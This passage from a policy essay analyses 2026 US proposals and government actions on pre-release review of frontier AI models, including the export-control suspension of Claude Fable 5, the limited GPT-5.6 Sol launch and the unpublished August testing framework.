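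Anthropic's framework sets no 30-day period before release, and the evaluator might not be examining the new model. Even if it were, the agency would probably have to wait for the launch before acting, because a finding of significant risk counts as a violation only for models "as deployed". After launch, the agency could seek a fine or a temporary restriction. Under one of Anthropic's options, the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would not have to prove the developer wrong about the biological risk, because the evaluator's finding is itself the violation.

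Releasing a model before its review is finished could also lead to a ban on releasing further models, if the law required the review or the evaluator had too little time to do it properly. This gives the developer a reason to wait but no duty to do so. Amodei's November principles could add that duty, because they would allow the law to block deployment.

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer could launch on day 21. In the compulsory stage it would have to pass the review first, and Hassabis doesn't say what happens if the standards body is late. Read literally, his rule, unlike OpenAI's, would make the developer wait, so a slow reviewer could block a model without making a decision. The rule also covers only the US market. The developer could launch the same model in other countries, and someone there could use it to make a weapon that harmed Americans.

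Neither default suits this case. OpenAI's default is sensible if the reviewer has found nothing and runs out of time, but not if there is an unresolved warning about biological weapons. A law could let the developer release the model if the deadline passes without a serious finding, and delay release for a further fixed period if there is one. The emergency power in the July text of the FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this. If a licensed reviewer judged the risk imminent, the Secretary of Commerce would learn of it by day 23 under the 72-hour reporting rule that Sexton describes, in time to suspend the model before launch.

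### The executive order of 2 June

The government was already expanding voluntary testing before the order. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Tech Policy Press).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government's access would last up to 30 days and end when those partners received the model, which could be well before the public did.

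The president's stated reason was that advanced AI brings new national security concerns. The order is based on his authority over federal agencies and places no duty on developers. It says nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified process that measures cyber abilities. The reviewer's warning in the example concerns biology, so the tests in the order would not cover it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

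### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days later the government went much further than its voluntary scheme. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

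An essay on the legal basis, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, identifies the document as an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses such letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited two provisions:

- a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on exports for military-intelligence use by users from certain countries, including Russia and China;
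- a statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The regulation is a poor fit for the letter, which applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not say what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. A more basic question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. A customer sees the answer but never the model's weights or code, and the bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to the essay, this argument is weak because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts ordinary finished software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the government's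 reading, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns beforehand. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was the part of the department that makes such assessments. He added that the letter, unlike a licence application, had not needed sign-off from other departments.

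Without the assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order. But testing with the government before launch gave Anthropic little protection against it. The company says it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, for thousands of hours in total. Sexton writes that the officials alerted to the jailbreak had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. A review law would have to specify whose conclusion counts, or a developer could satisfy one office and have a different office block its model three days later.

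The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. He also said on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could not learn from either statement what it would have to do to avoid similar controls.

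None of the three proposals would itself have authorised this order, though none would repeal the export rules either. If the agency Anthropic proposes could act only on the four listed violations, an outsider's report of a jailbreak would not have been enough. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could only have recommended a fix. The body Hassabis proposes would have worked with the developer to repair the flaw.

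### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI avoided a similar shock by negotiating before its launch. On 26 June it released GPT‑5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had done so at the government's request, and it cited no legal order. The Next Web (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that officials were approving access customer by customer.

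OpenAI did not give the officials' reasons. Axios attributed the intervention to fears about cyberattacks, which is plausible because OpenAI presented cybersecurity as one of the model's largest improvements. But OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical cyber threshold in the company's safety framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The government may have been applying a stricter threshold than OpenAI's, or it may have wanted more time, but the public record doesn't show which.

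OpenAI accepted the restriction as the best route to a wider launch within weeks, but did not want it to become the long-term default. It said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI could have refused the request, but what had just happened to Anthropic may have discouraged it from doing so.

Kessler later made that threat fairly explicit. When Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order.

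### The August framework

The government finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order classified the cyber tests but not the framework. A White House official responded that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details.

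Unnamed sources revealed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. Companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. A small developer could therefore train a model without knowing whether the government would expect to see it before release.

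### The case for a power to block

Hatheway argued in May, before the order, that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She was writing about the government's early plans, but her objection applies equally to OpenAI's blueprint, because a developer can launch a model after reading a damning report and still comply with the review requirement.

The usual reply is that publication itself has consequences, since customers may leave and injured people may sue. This works reasonably well when the public can understand the finding, but badly for the model in the example, because the evaluator could not safely publish what the model had explained about biological weapons. Readers would see a short warning and a confident response from the company, with little evidence for deciding which to believe.

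Competition gives developers another reason to launch. Suppose two rivals each have a model that needs another month of safety work. If both wait, each loses $1 billion. If only one waits, it loses $3 billion because customers move to its rival, while the rival's net cost is $0.5 billion because it gains those customers. If both launch, later accidents cost each of them $2 billion. Each company therefore loses less by launching, whatever the other does, even though both would lose less if both waited than if both launched.

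In this invented example, each company does better by launching. Launching costs it $0.5 billion instead of $1 billion if its rival waits, and $2 billion instead of $3 billion if its rival launches. Both therefore launch and lose $2 billion each, although they would have lost only $1 billion each if both had waited. A rule that holds back both models solves this problem, but a rule that only makes the companies publish their findings may not. Real companies do sometimes hold back on their own, as Anthropic did in April when it limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. Hatheway considers that decision a warning too, because it left public safety to the judgement of a few executives.

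Sexton, writing for Third Way, thinks the government already has a standing veto, which it uses through executive orders and export directives. He wants Congress to replace it with a mandatory review that can stop a release. Ball opposes this kind of control but describes the current situation in much the same way. He argued in June that the voluntary order was creating an involuntary licensing system. If they are right, a law that doesn't include the power to block a release would leave the informal veto in place.

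### The case against, and some replies

Ball sets out his objections in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in late June. He has a tie to OpenAI, whose launch the government had just restricted. He says at the start that nothing in the essay is an official or unofficial view of the company, but doesn't describe his role there. He had also worked in Trump's White House, where he contributed to the AI Action Plan. Ball accepts that the risks are serious and that the government has to address them, but he objects to how it was doing so.

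Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a month before the framework was ready. But he was right to doubt that the eventual standard would be public. The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the list of dangers, the level of risk that would stop a release, or the steps for an appeal. Congress could require the government to publish all three.

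**Political favouritism.** Sexton, who supports a blocking power, also worries about favouritism. He asks whether officials would have treated a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 as they treated Fable's, given the administration's bad relations with Anthropic. The question is harder to dismiss after the August court ruling that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights when it labelled the company a supply chain risk under one law. In September, however, an appeals court upheld a second designation under another law. Both cases concerned the Pentagon, so they don't establish the Commerce Department's motives. The government also restricted OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply targeting Anthropic. But OpenAI got to negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic lost a model that was already in use.

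At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank quoted by TechCentral, warned that the government could now use export orders against any company that "becomes inconvenient". Anthropic's framework would guard against this with fast judicial review and equal treatment for equally capable models. These protections would help only if officials had to use the new procedure. Congress would therefore have to require that any safety-based ban on a US model be made under the review law, and limit export controls to genuine exports.

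Ball says developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, a company could lose a quarter of it to a 30-day hold on release. The loss would be smaller if every leading developer faced the same hold, because rival models would also arrive later. It would be largest if the government stopped only one company, as it did in June, or if competitors abroad didn't have to wait.

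An agency might also take far longer than 30 days. Sexton notes that the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years before the agency approved it. He thinks decisions to block or release a model should therefore be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. He writes that officials dismissed CAISI's new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. He adds that the rest of the staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order. Kessler nevertheless pointed to CAISI as the source of the government's assessments. Sexton puts the agency's budget at $15 million and wants it to get at least $100 million a year.

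An unreliable reviewer with a veto could block more acceptable models than dangerous ones. Suppose 5% of frontier models are too dangerous to release, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones. In 1,000 reviews, it would block 40 dangerous models and 95 acceptable ones, so about 70% of its vetoes would be mistakes.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates, but independent errors, has to confirm each veto. It would confirm about 32 of the correct vetoes and 10 of the mistaken ones, so roughly three-quarters of the final vetoes would be right. However, another eight dangerous models would reach the public. A temporary hold would keep those models from being released until the second review was finished.

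Ball fears that only the government and a few powerful companies will be able to use the best models. He also argues that developers can't perfect their safeguards without large numbers of real users. This is a good argument against leaving a model with trusted partners indefinitely. It is less persuasive for a model that helps people make biological weapons, since the first failure could kill many people. Ball thinks it is probably prudent to start with cautious guardrails and relax them with experience.

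Most of these objections are about secret, open-ended decisions by officials who need not justify them. They have much less force against a short hold that requires a written finding from a qualified reviewer, applies to all developers alike and expires unless a court extends it. The objection about expertise is the exception, because no procedure can make up for a reviewer that doesn't understand the model. Congress would therefore have to fund CAISI properly before giving it even a limited power to block releases.

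### Open and foreign models

A court order can close an online service overnight, as Anthropic closed Fable 5, but it can't recall published weights. The power Anthropic proposes to restrict models already in use would therefore achieve little if the developer in the example published its weights on day 21. Safeguards would also matter less because users could remove them, so a reviewer should mainly ask what an open model can do without them. In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes reviewing the system as the public will get it. For an open model, that should amount to the same test if the reviewer assumes that users will modify it.

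The case for deciding before release is strongest for open models, but the August framework excludes them entirely. It also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The exclusion protects the many people who use open models for research and defence, but a developer whose closed model falls under the framework could avoid review by releasing it openly.

Export controls also can't keep a Chinese model out of the United States, because they only restrict American technology leaving the country. Executive Order 13873, which the Harvard Law Review essay mentions, targets information technology from foreign adversaries and might fit better. But the order relies on an emergency-powers law that bars controls on "informational materials", and someone who published a model's weights for download could argue that the weights qualify. Hassabis's rule for the US market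 would be clearer, though it would mainly affect companies that want American customers.

### Updates and internal use

A reviewer can't repeat a full examination every time a developer adjusts a model. OpenAI would exempt minor updates from a new evaluation, and Anthropic would exempt them from a new system card. Hassabis doesn't address updates.

Comparing each version with the one before it creates a loophole. If the law required a new review for a 10% gain on some test, a developer could release five updates that each gain 9% without a required review, and the fifth version would score about 1.54 times (1.09⁵) as high as the original. Measuring each update against the last reviewed version would fix this. The change would also eventually appear in Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports, which have to cover material changes in capability since the previous report.

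Blocking a release also doesn't prevent internal use. In the example, the developer could keep the model from the public and still run thousands of its own agents on it. A strict release rule might even encourage this, because a company that can't sell its best model has more computing power to spare for running it in research. OpenAI's periodic assessments would reveal such use to the government but not stop it. Anthropic's framework refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", so the agency's power to restrict deployed models might extend to them, though only in extreme cases.

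The Fable 5 letter also applied inside Anthropic, barring its foreign employees from using the models. The government probably had a stronger legal case for this than for restricting customers. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights is probably a release of technology under the export rules. But nationality is a poor measure of danger inside an AI company. The letter would have stopped a foreign safety researcher from studying the model while leaving American staff free to use it to train the next one.
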